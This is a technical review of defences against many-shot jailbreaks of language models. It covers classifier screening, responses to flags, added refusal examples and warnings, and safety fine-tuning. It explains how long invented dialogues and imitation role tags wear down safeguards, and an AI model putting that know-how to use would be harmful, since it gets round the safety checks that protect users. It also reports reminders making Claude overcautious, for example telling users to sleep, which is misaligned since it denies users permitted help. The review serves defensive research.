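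Checking a conversation after every turn also makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, a 200-turn chat would have an 18% chance of at least one. In practice the figure would be lower, because neighbouring checks share most of their text and tend to produce the same errors. Developers should still measure the false-alarm rate over whole conversations, because that rate shows how often users with long chats, such as novelists, are wrongly flagged.

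A service can reduce false alarms by screening only the chats long enough to contain a many-shot attack. If 1% of the million chats were that long and all 100 attacks were among them, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 300 false alarms along with the 92 catches, so nearly a quarter of the flags would be correct. But all the false alarms would fall on people with long conversations, and the rate for them could be higher than 3%. The service could spare some of them by exempting chats in which it had verified the assistant's replies, but it would then need another defence against gradual escalation.

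Another option is to run a second classifier on the first one's flags. If Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the hierarchical detector's flags and the two made independent mistakes, about 72 correct flags and 1,600 false alarms would remain. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, since the two are likely to make mistakes on the same harmless chats. People could still manage to review that many, whereas reviewing the original 28,000 at two minutes each would take more than 900 hours. Human review also means that staff read private conversations, nearly all of them innocent.

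### What to do after a flag

With so many false alarms, how the service responds to a flagged conversation matters as much as the classifier. The table compares how the main responses affect an attacker and someone 200 exchanges into working on a novel.

| Response | Effect on a many-shot attacker | Cost to the novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one reply | Loses the answer but can try again | Has to reword one request |
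| Warn the user or ask about their purpose | Little, unless the service also withholds the reply | A short interruption |
| Answer without the flagged text | Loses the effect of the examples | The model loses part of the story |
| Switch to a stricter model or instructions | Has to overcome stronger safeguards | Possible refusals and a change of style |
| End the conversation | Can resend the same prompt in seconds | Loses the working context of the whole book |

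Ending the conversation is the worst of these trade-offs. The novelist loses the most, while a many-shot attacker loses almost nothing, because the attacker's history was invented and a script can send it again. Restarting can help someone whose task fits in one message, but it rarely helps someone writing a novel. A service that wants to stop repeated attacks would do better to limit the account's attempts after several confirmed flags.

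Withholding a single reply is usually a better first response to a likely many-shot attack. It denies the attacker the harmful answer and leaves the rest of the conversation intact. A legitimate user can see what happened and reword the request. But the attacker also learns that the detector fired, and can use this to search for a version that passes, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on other filters did.

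Removing the flagged text before answering works particularly well against many-shot attacks, because without the examples the model will probably refuse the final question. But it can also harm legitimate uses. If someone supplied 300 hateful comments as labelled examples to teach the model to moderate, removing them would make its answers worse, and the user might not realise why. The service should therefore tell users when it has removed text.

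Switching to a stricter model raises the same issue. The novelist might notice only that the assistant had become cautious and no longer wrote in the narrator's voice. The change would hardly matter for a customer-service chatbot, which needs little continuity.

Mishra and colleagues recommend responding in stages. The service first warns the user and asks what they intend, then adds obstacles such as confirmation steps or identity checks, then switches to a more conservative model or stricter instructions, and ends the session only if the risk persists. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest similar steps for agents, such as restricting access to sensitive databases or asking a person to approve an action. These measures limit what an attacker can do while still letting a mistakenly flagged user finish most of their work.

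Staged responses suit gradual escalation because the service has several turns to react. But a many-shot attack can arrive complete in one request, and the first reply may be all the attacker wants. The service therefore has to finish checking a long pasted or imported history before it sends a reply, even if it starts with only a warning in ordinary chats.

Liu and colleagues give 0.65 as an example threshold for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool where false alarms are more disruptive. Their software can also apply several thresholds in one deployment, so a service could ask a question at a low score and withhold a reply only at a high one.

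The service also has to decide how long a flag should last. Mishra and colleagues suggest clearing it only after the risk score has stayed low for some time, which stops an attacker from removing it with one harmless message. But the score may never stay low for long while a user is writing a crime novel. If a reviewer reads the flagged chapter and finds nothing wrong, the service should be able to clear the flag and raise the threshold for that conversation, while still checking each new reply.

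## Adding warnings or refusal examples to the prompt

A service can also leave a suspicious conversation intact and add text before the model answers, such as a warning about tricks or an example of an assistant refusing a harmful request. Adding text takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a service could do it on every request without running a classifier first. Researchers have tested three versions of this defense against many-shot attacks, and the versions differ most in where they put the text.

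| Defence | What the service adds | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| In-Context Defense (2023) | Harmful requests, each with a refusal | Before everything the user sent |
| Cautionary Warning Defense (2024) | A paragraph of warning and a one-line reminder | The paragraph before the user's input, the reminder after it |
| SafeEnd (2026) | One harmful request with a refusal | After the user's final request |

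### Refusal examples before the input

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed the In-Context Defense in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The developer gives a safety-trained model some harmful requests and records its refusals, then places these pairs of requests and refusals before every user's input. The experiments used only one or two pairs. One of the attacks tested adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. The defence cut that attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 21% to 0%.

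That attack contained no examples of compliance to compete with the refusals. To explain why so few refusals can work, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of a harmful mode with weight λ and a safe mode with weight 1 − λ, much as Zhang and colleagues did later. They assume that each example is more probable under its own mode than under the other by a factor of at least e^Δ. To bring the expected harmfulness of the answer within ε of the safe mode's level, it is then enough to use

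k ≥ (1/Δ) · ( ln 2 + ln(1/(1−λ)) + ln(1/ε) )

refusals. An attacker who wants to get within ε of the harmful mode needs the same formula with ln(1/λ) in place of ln(1/(1−λ)). Safety training makes λ small, which favours the defender. With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 2, values picked only for illustration, the defender needs three refusals and the attacker needs seven harmful examples.

But this formula describes a prompt that contains only refusals. In a many-shot attack, the refusals share the prompt with far more harmful examples. If h harmful examples and s refusals all carry about the same weight w, the two-mode model gives

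P(harmful mode) = σ( log(λ/(1−λ)) + (h − s)·w )

so each refusal cancels one harmful example. Twenty refusals would leave a 205-shot attack as strong as an undefended attack with 185 shots.

### A warning before and after the input

Anil and colleagues compared two such defenses on Claude 2.0. For the first, they recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand and put the same 20 pairs of questions and refusals before every attack. The second was a warning in two parts. Before the attack, they added a paragraph telling the model that the coming question might be a trick and that it could refuse, but also that the question might be harmless, so it should consider the intent carefully. After the final question, they added the line "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles."

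At 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defence, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warning. The pattern was similar in shorter attacks, down to 8 shots. Anil and colleagues thought more refusal examples might help, but considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

The paper is unclear about which requests these percentages describe. The main text attributes them to the deception category, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. With 256 questions, 2% would be about five successful attacks. The 7-point drop from the refusal examples could be due to chance at a single length, although a small drop appeared at every length.

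The comparison also changes both the type of text added and its position. The refusals were examples placed entirely before the attack, while the warning was an instruction placed partly after it. The warning might have worked because of its content or because its last line was so close to the answer. To find out which, a developer could test the warning and the refusals each in both positions.

A model that reads a warning before every answer could become more cautious with crime novelists and security engineers. Anil and colleagues did not measure this in their experiment and left the effect on usefulness for future work. In Anthropic's public summary, they said the successful methods classified the prompt as well as modifying it, and that they were still studying the effect on usefulness. Classifying first would keep the warning out of most users' prompts, but the defence would then do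 nothing against attacks the classifier missed.

The 2% figure is a 2024 result for a model Anthropic released in 2023, and the attacker didn't know about the warning. Two other defences that add text to the prompt failed almost completely once Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each one.

### One refusal example after the request

SafeEnd, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, puts a single refusal example after the user's request. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant replies, "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." The service uses the same example for every model and every request.

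The table shows the percentage of many-shot attacks on HarmBench that succeeded with each defence. The refusal examples are ten pairs added in the style of Wei and colleagues. The perplexity filter rejects text to which the model assigns a low probability. In answer ranking, the model writes five candidate answers and chooses among them.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
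|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Refusal examples | 55.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 56.5 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Answer ranking | 52.0 | 31.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| SafeEnd | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The perplexity filter probably did little because a many-shot prompt is ordinary prose, to which a model doesn't assign low probability. Chen and colleagues couldn't run the filter on the two commercial models because it needs token probabilities.

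SafeEnd also remained effective as the attacks got longer. Between 32 and 256 shots, the attack success rate stayed at or below 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against Crescendo and X-Teaming, in which several models work together to steer a conversation towards a harmful answer, the reported success rate was 0.0% for all four models in the table on both HarmBench and AdvBench.

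The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot request on Llama. Ten refusal examples added 0.3 seconds, the perplexity filter added 0.9 seconds, and answer ranking added 7.5 seconds.

Chen and colleagues then moved the same example to other positions in Llama's prompt. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack and test set | Example at the start | Example in the middle | Example at the end |
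|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot, HarmBench | 58.0 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| Many-shot, AdvBench | 69.0 | 51.2 | 4.5 |
| Crescendo, HarmBench | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Crescendo, AdvBench | 80.3 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

Placing the example at the start of the prompt barely improved on the undefended 63.5%. This is the most useful result in the study for a developer because it isolates the effect of position, which the earlier test of warnings did not. It also suggests that the In-Context Defense failed against long attacks not only because the harmful examples outnumbered its refusals, but also because the refusals came first.

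### Does temporary fine-tuning explain the result?

Chen and colleagues based SafeEnd on their theory that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning. They measured the drift of the model's internal state towards the region of harmless prompts. They did not report the same measurement with the refusal example added, so there is no direct evidence that the example moves the state back.

The fine-tuning part comes from an approximation. If the N examples changed the model's weights by one small training step, the state Z at question x would move by about

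ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the NLL of the answer in example i, and η is the size of the imaginary step. The gradient ∇Lᵢ gives the direction in which changing the weights would affect that answer's probability, and ∇Z(x) describes how such a change would affect the state. The approximation is "first-order" because it adds up the effects of the examples and ignores how they interact. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal shifts the state in the opposite direction, cancelling the harmful shift.

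This doesn't explain why position matters so much. A sum is the same in any order, so a refusal at the start should help as much as one at the end. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training maps all kinds of harmful requests to a small "refusal" region, which gives a refusal an unusually large gradient. But the gradient would be just as large at the start, where the refusal did almost nothing.

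The formula also describes the wrong part of the prompt. Models such as Llama and Qwen process text left to right, so their internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text added after a question can't change the state at the question, only at later tokens, including the last one, from which the model begins its answer.

The formula also doesn't predict that drift grows with the number of examples. It divides the sum by N, so 200 similar examples would shift the state about as far as 20 would, unless η also grew with the length of the prompt.

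The drift may still be real, but it could have several causes. A control with harmless examples of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from harmful content. Harmless examples may themselves affect safety, however. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* reports that mixing harmless examples into the attack reduced harmful compliance on some of the four models tested and increased it on others.

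A simpler explanation for SafeEnd is that the model tends to continue whatever pattern it read last. After 32 harmful answers and one refusal, the refusal is the most recent example of how the assistant behaves. This would also fit the success of the warning that ended with a reminder. This explanation is less reassuring, because an attacker may be able to change how the model interprets the last few lines.

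### How far to trust the figures

It is unclear how many shots were used for the main results. Chen and colleagues report a 39.5% attack success rate against undefended Qwen there, but 22.0% with 32 shots in their test of longer attacks. If 22.0% is the right figure for 32 shots, SafeEnd cut success by about 18 points instead of 36, which is still a large improvement.

The attacks were probably short, too. The average GPT-4o prompt, including the refusal example, was 2,649 tokens. If it held 32 shots, each shot was about 80 tokens, and 256 shots would be about 21,000. That is less than a third of the length of the longest prompts in Anil and colleagues' study. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attack that fills a million-token window.

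SafeEnd's example also closely matched the attack in form. Chen and colleagues checked that every harmful question in their attack examples began with "How can I", and the question in SafeEnd's example begins with the same words. A refusal may be more effective when it looks like the latest item in the series. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether SafeEnd works as well when the attacker phrases the questions differently, writes in another language or uses unfamiliar role tags.

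On Llama, the refusal examples at the start removed between 12.5% and 14.3% of successful attacks in all eight combinations of attack and test set, even though the attacks ranged from invented exchanges to Crescendo. With a few hundred requests in each test, chance alone would normally produce more variation. This doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it is a good reason to replicate the result independently.

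With SafeEnd, many-shot attacks on HarmBench succeeded 3.5% to 4.5% of the time across all four models, compared with about 10% to 63.5% without a defense. The remaining successes could be errors by LlamaGuard-3, which judged the responses, or a few requests that every model answers. A person could quickly find out by reading them.

The largest gap in the tests is still the lack of an attacker who knows the defence, and Chen and colleagues call for tests with more adaptive attackers. The example is fixed and public, so such an attacker could add similar refusals to the invented dialogue, each followed by a harmful answer, and teach the model to comply even after refusing. The model learns in context from the defender's text as much as from the attacker's. A fixed warning also needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

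A service could choose its refusal examples at random from a large secret set. This might stop an attacker from copying the exact words, but the model could still learn the general pattern, so testers should assume that the attacker knows the method and has a few samples.

### How the model answers a harmless request

SafeEnd puts an unrelated question and a refusal between a user's request and the model's answer. If a user asks for a bread recipe, the model has to recognize that it should answer that request, even though the prompt ends with a refusal to help with something else.

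On ordinary tests, the models seem to have rarely replied to the wrong question, since doing so often would have sharply lowered their scores. GPT-4o's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 93.8 to 93.6, and none of the four models lost more than 0.7 points on any of the seven tests of usefulness.

Chen and colleagues also measured over-refusal on the two small models.

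| Model and test | Refused without SafeEnd | Refused with SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Qwen's refusals on one test doubled, but from a very low base. These results are decent evidence that SafeEnd doesn't make small models much more cautious about short questions. They are weaker evidence about long conversations with alarming content, because the two long-context tests use harmless documents and count correct answers to questions about them.

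Suppose a moderator gives the model 300 labelled comments, followed by one to label. SafeEnd would add a question and a refusal that don't fit the series. If recent text has as much influence as the position results suggest, the model might refuse or stop using the moderator's labels. A security engineer could have a different problem, because a question about bypassing security checks resembles one they might legitimately ask when testing their own software. Tests of these cases should use full-length prompts and count wrong labels as well as refusals.

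The exact format probably matters too. The paper's appendix gives the wording of the example, but not which role tags surround it or whether anything tells the model to return to the user's question. Developers should check the accompanying code for these details before copying the method. Some may not be able to use separate turns, because the API for recent Claude models rejects requests that end with an assistant message. With those models, the example would have to be quoted inside another message.

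The service should also remove the refusal example after each reply. If the examples stayed in the history, a novelist on the 200th exchange would unknowingly have sent the model 200 refusals. The service would then have created a many-shot prompt that teaches the model to refuse.

### Reminders in deployed products

Anthropic already adds reminders to some users' messages in its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the English system prompt of 18 January 2026, which lists six kinds of reminder, including an ethics reminder, a cyber warning and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic may send them when a classifier flags the user's message or some other condition applies.

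The long-conversation reminder goes at the end of the user's message, the position that worked best in Chen and colleagues' tests. Anthropic says it is meant to help Claude remember its instructions in long conversations, and doesn't present it as a defence against many-shot attacks. In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

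When reminders appear inside the user's message, users can forge them by writing text that claims to come from Anthropic. The system prompt therefore states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be wary of tagged text in a user's message that encourages it to act against its values. If Claude follows these instructions, an attacker gains nothing by forging a reminder. A developer who adds warnings to user messages could use the same instructions.

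Developers can also keep the warning separate from the user's text. With Claude Opus 4.8 and later models, Anthropic lets them add a system message after a user's turn. A later beta feature lets them limit this message to the current turn, so that reminders don't pile up in the history. Vectara, a company whose software runs AI agents, can add reminders to the user's input or a tool's output at every turn. Its documentation claims that an instruction from the first turn is effectively invisible by turn 40, but this is a vendor's description, not a measurement.

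Outsiders can't easily check which reminders a product uses now. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule that he couldn't find in its published prompt. According to the model's reply, which may be incomplete or wrong, the rule came from one of several extra blocks of text that follow the core prompt.

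Evidence about how reminders affect users is weak. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, argues that Anthropic's reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic and damages users' trust. This is an opinion piece without measurements, but the complaint is plausible, and a test of refusals would miss such a change even if it were obvious to a novelist using Claude.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude telling them to go to sleep, sometimes repeatedly. No one has established the cause, though a long-conversation reminder is one possible explanation. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who called the habit a "character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models.

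A provider could measure the effect of a reminder by asking people to compare replies generated with and without it in long, harmless conversations. Repeating the comparison at 20, 100 and 200 exchanges would show whether the reminder becomes more disruptive in longer conversations.

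## Why ordinary safety training only delays the attack

Refusal examples and reminders don't change the model, so a service has to add them again in every conversation. Training changes the model's weights and could, in principle, make it resist the attack without any extra text. Developers already use two kinds of training to make models refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model prompts with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more common.

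Anil and colleagues tested both kinds of training on models from the Claude 2.0 family in their 2024 study. Both increased the number of examples an attacker needed, but neither slowed the rate at which extra examples helped.

### General safety training

The first experiments followed the training that a chat model receives anyway. Anil and colleagues measured the attack at several points during supervised fine-tuning, using insults, and during reinforcement learning, using insults and deception. The intercept rose as training went on, so a harmful answer became less probable at any given number of shots. The exponent did not fall. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept as decreasing, but this looks like a slip, since the main text describes an increase.)

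Reinforcement learning can also change how strongly a model concentrates its probability on its most likely answers, which could raise the NLL of a harmful answer without making the model safer. To check this, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread across answers, between 0.7 and 1.9. The best setting lowered the intercept slightly, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

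### Training on the attack itself

They then trained a model on many-shot prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gave eight kinds of prompt. The final answer was always harmless. They included harmless prompts so that the model would keep its ability to use long inputs.

After about a billion tokens of this supervised training, researchers tested the model with up to 30 shots. The intercept had risen again, but the exponent was largely unchanged. The tests included prompt lengths from the training data, so a failure to generalize from 10-shot prompts to longer ones can't fully explain the result. Even at the trained lengths, extra examples seem to have helped the attacker about as much as before.

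The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller Claude 2.0 model and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 shots. The attacks might work at first, but the scoring model would then penalise the harmful answers. The result was the same even when attack prompts made up half of the training mix.

Raising the floor, K, could also have stopped the attack, but neither kind of training changed K significantly. A test that ends at 30 shots could easily miss a small change in K, but it would probably have detected one large enough to stop the attack early.

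Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a different kind of training would work better, and Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope.

### Did the model stop learning from good examples?

Harmless examples normally made harmless answers more probable. As a side effect of the supervised training, they eventually stopped doing so, and the slope for harmless answers approached zero.

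Despite this, the model could still learn from its prompt, since harmful examples raised the probability of harmful answers at about the same rate as before. Losing this in-context learning would be a serious problem for a moderator who uses 300 labelled comments to teach the model a task. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned during training what the harmless answers looked like, so examples of them added little.

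The experiment doesn't show whether the model had become worse at learning new tasks. To find out, a developer would have to test it on a task whose answers it could not have learned in training, such as sorting customers' questions into a bank's own categories.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raised the NLL of harmless answers. Anil and colleagues think this happened because training on general conversations moved the model's style away from that of the test answers.

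### How examples can undo training

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why safety training might only delay the attack. It treats the model as if it were using Bayes' theorem to work out which of several behaviours the prompt calls for.

As in Zhang and colleagues' two-mode model, the next answer is drawn from a mixture of behaviours, each weighted by its prior probability and by how well it fits the examples in the prompt. Safety training lowers the prior probability of the harmful behaviour, but if it leaves the behaviour itself intact, enough harmful examples can restore its weight.

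With one harmful and one safe behaviour, the probability of a harmful answer after n harmful examples is

p(n) = [ ρ·a^(κn+1) + (1−ρ)·b^(κn+1) ] / [ ρ·a^(κn) + (1−ρ)·b^(κn) ]

Here ρ is the prior of the harmful behaviour, a is the probability of the harmful answer under the harmful behaviour, and b is the probability of that same answer under the safe behaviour. The efficiency κ sets how much the model learns from each example. Arora and colleagues call κ K, but their K is unrelated to the floor K in the power law. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical.

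Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.008 and κ = 0.1. Every ten examples then multiply the odds of the harmful behaviour by 100. If its prior is 1 in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to 100 to 9,999 after 10 examples and are about even after 20. The table shows the resulting probability of a harmful answer, both for this prior and for one that training has made a hundred times smaller.

| Harmful examples | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
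|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 79% | 40% |
| 40 | 80% | 79% |

The attacker needs only ten more examples to offset the hundredfold reduction. The reduction also barely changes the answer to a question asked alone, so a test without examples would miss most of its effect.

The weight of the harmful behaviour follows the same S-curve that Zhang and colleagues use, with w = κ·ln(a/b). They identify three ways to keep that weight low: reduce the prior (as ordinary safety training does), allow fewer examples, or make each example count for less. For the last, they suggest adding harmless examples as counter-evidence, but adding eight to every prompt lowered one model's average benchmark score from 79.1 to 76.8.

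This account could also explain why good examples stopped helping after supervised training. If the safe behaviour already has almost all the weight, more good examples can hardly increase that weight.

### Bringing suppressed behaviours back

Arora and colleagues tested the explanation by training small models from scratch on artificial text, with equal amounts from each of five random processes. They then fine-tuned the models on only one process and checked whether examples in the prompt could bring back the other four.

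Smaller amounts of fine-tuning greatly changed the priors but left the models' knowledge of each process mostly intact, so examples could still bring back the suppressed processes. More fine-tuning also damaged that knowledge, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped working. Training can therefore do more than delay a behaviour's return. But the largest fine-tuning runs used as much data as five passes through the original training set, and such heavy training on refusals could remove knowledge that legitimate users need.

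They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It affected more of the models' knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also affected knowledge of the process they wanted to keep.

Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. They built many-shot prompts from HarmBench requests and measured the probability that the answer would open with "Here is how". The trained version had a lower fitted prior for the harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour's weight close to 1. The researchers took this as evidence that instruction training changes only the priors.

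Their own fitted values make this less certain.

| Fitted value for the HarmBench attack | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening under the harmful behaviour (a) | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Learning efficiency (κ) | 0.015 | 0.035 |

If only the prior had changed, the values in both rows would be the same before and after training. The fall in *a* would raise the lowest possible NLL from about 0.2 to 0.9, much as a higher floor in the power law would. But *a* may have fallen only because the trained model tends to begin compliant answers with other words.

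The formula is also not clearly better than the alternatives. Across seven models and six datasets, its typical error was 16% of the average measured value, compared with 17% for the power law, and most differences between the formulas tested were not statistically significant. On the HarmBench attacks, its error ranged from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to more than 100% for Gemma 2B. In the experiments with artificial text, it predicted the rest of the curve better than the power law did when both were fitted to the first 5% of the data, but slightly worse when they were fitted to the first 10%. A developer could fit both curves and plan for whichever predicts the shorter successful attack. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

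*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports similar S-shaped curves. It also covers activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal state. Steering acted like a change in the prior and shifted how many examples it took for the model's behaviour to change suddenly. So a defence that steers the model towards safety might also only delay the attack.

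### Can a long enough prompt always succeed?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has reduced but not removed. Their proof relies on these premises:

1. The model is a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. Anyone can describe a model this way by dividing the sources of its training text into two groups.
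2. The ill-behaved component has some weight λ above zero.
3. The components remain distinguishable. In text typical of the ill-behaved component, each new sentence is on average more probable under that component by a factor of at least e^β, however much text came before it.
4. The ill-behaved component behaves badly after any prompt.
5. The attacker can use as long a prompt as necessary.

Each sentence of such text then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by about e^β. To make the model behave as badly as that component, within a margin of ε, it is enough to use

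(1/β) · ( ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

sentences. Because the formula uses the logarithm of λ, even a tiny weight gives little protection. With λ at one in 26 billion, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, three sentences are enough. These values of λ and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

One test of the argument used Llama 2 13B. A copy of the model was fine-tuned to be disagreeable, and the copy's statements were used to attack the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The method resembles a many-shot attack in which a model without safety training writes the compliant answers.

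But a disagreeable tone is much easier to elicit than dangerous instructions, which took far more text to draw out of Claude 2.0. The fine-tuned copy was also only a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, which nobody can extract from a real model. And the proof covers only the next sentence, so a model could begin to comply and then stop.

### Which premises a defence could break

The second premise fails only if training removes the harmful behaviour completely. This is hard because language models normally give every possible text at least a small probability. A developer could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The model might then still agree to help, but its instructions would be less useful.

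A more promising target is the third premise, that every new sentence adds evidence. Suppose the first sentence raises the log-odds by 10, and each later sentence adds half as much as the one before. However long the prompt is, the total stays below 20, too little to overcome a prior with ln(1/λ) = 24. The evidence from each sentence has to shrink quickly, though, because Wolf and colleagues show that the argument can still hold if that evidence declines as a power of the prompt's length.

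Current safety training may shorten the attack instead of delaying it. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the model before safety training. Training probably made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. Unless ln(1/λ) also rose more than fivefold, the attack would need fewer sentences after training. Wolf and colleagues present this only as a conjecture.

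A token limit breaks the fifth premise, and they accept that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. Checking that the assistant actually wrote its earlier replies could help too. In a real conversation, each refusal adds evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to supply more text to overcome it. An invented history contains no refusals unless the attacker adds them.

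The proof applies to what the model writes, so a filter can still stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. Wolf and colleagues considered a service that generates several replies and shows the safest one. If β = 10, choosing among 100 replies lengthens the attack needed by less than half a sentence, because a long enough attack makes all the replies harmful. The service must still show one of them, whereas a filter could withhold them all.

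### Is a delay enough?

A delay can be enough if the attack no longer fits in the context window. Anil and colleagues concluded that existing safety training was enough against the short version of the attack but failed in long context windows.

But the attacker can lower C by adding another jailbreak, so an attack that had become too long for the window may fit again. The same problem arises in the Bayesian account. In the example with two priors, a jailbreak that made the harmful behaviour's prior a hundred times larger would cancel the whole benefit of training.

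The delay may also be shorter in larger models, since their exponents tend to be higher. A developer who relies on the delay should therefore measure it with combined attacks. They should repeat the test for each new model and whenever the context window grows, even if the model is otherwise unchanged.

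## Training on attack examples with safe answers

After the training that Anil and colleagues tried, attackers needed longer attacks, but each extra example still helped them about as much as before. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery used a similar method on Llama 3.1 8B, and on most of their tests extra examples stopped helping. Both teams trained on attacks that ended with a safe answer, but Ackerman and Panickssery used much longer attacks with a variety of role tags.

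### The recipe

They started with sets of questions, each with a bad answer and a good one. To make a 20-shot attack, they picked 20 questions at random with their bad answers, then added one more question with its good answer. The good answer was a refusal for harmful questions and an ordinary polite reply for the insults data, where the questions are innocent. The attacks had 8 to 49 shots for harmful questions and 8 to 65 for insults, with 24 attacks at each length.

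Half of the attacks used the model's real role tags. The other half put the invented dialogue inside a single user message with random imitation tags, as an attacker would have to do if the service removed the real tags. Some of these attacks kept the same imitation tags throughout and others changed them along the way, and both styles worked about equally well.

Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which here is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the text the developer wants the model to produce. The researchers calculated the loss only on the final safe answer. The dozens of harmful answers in each attack were therefore part of the model's input, but it was trained to produce only the refusal or polite reply that followed.

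They mixed in ordinary conversations about science and everyday topics so that the model would keep its normal behaviour. They also added a few puzzles in which the model had to continue a number sequence after seeing examples in the user's message, because a model that ignored all examples would resist the attack but be much less useful.

The training set had about 4,000 examples, and the model went through it once. If the attacks covered every length in the stated ranges, about 2,400 examples were attacks. The training updated all of the model's weights but needed only one rented graphics processor, so any developer who already fine-tunes models could afford it.

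### How much it helped

The table shows the percentage of answers that the two judges rated appropriate. The third set of harmful questions had 28 shots and the others had 48.

| Requests | Real tags, before training | Real tags, after | Imitation tags, before | Imitation tags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 54–56 | 98 | 99 | 97–98 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
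| Harmful questions, third set | 78–79 | 96 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Insults | 3–4 | 97–100 | 27–46 | 98–99 |

The second and third sets were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than how to refuse particular questions. The biggest improvement was on insults, where removing the real tags had helped least. On harmful questions with imitation tags, the original model was already close to 100%, so these ratings could not show any benefit from adding training to sanitisation.

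Training is therefore most valuable when nobody can guarantee that the real tags will be removed, as is usual with open models, which other people run on their own hardware. Ackerman and Panickssery recommend training in this case, but they note that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training with further fine-tuning.

The slopes, again measured per doubling of the number of shots, show a benefit that does not appear in the ratings. A negative slope means that extra examples help the attacker.

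| Requests | Imitation tags, before training | Imitation tags, after | Real tags, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful questions, second set | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Harmful questions, third set | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Where the slope is positive, more examples made the harmful answer slightly less probable. The model may have learned to treat a series of harmful answers as a reason to refuse. If so, the trained model no longer meets one premise of Wolf and colleagues' proof, that each new piece of bad text adds evidence for the ill-behaved component.

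The exception is the first set of harmful questions, where the slope stayed clearly negative even though the training questions came from that set. The training attacks were also as long as the test attacks, so the results don't show whether the slope stays flat in attacks longer than any the model trained on, which is what the operator of a service with a million-token window most needs to know.

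### Checking the 256-shot projection

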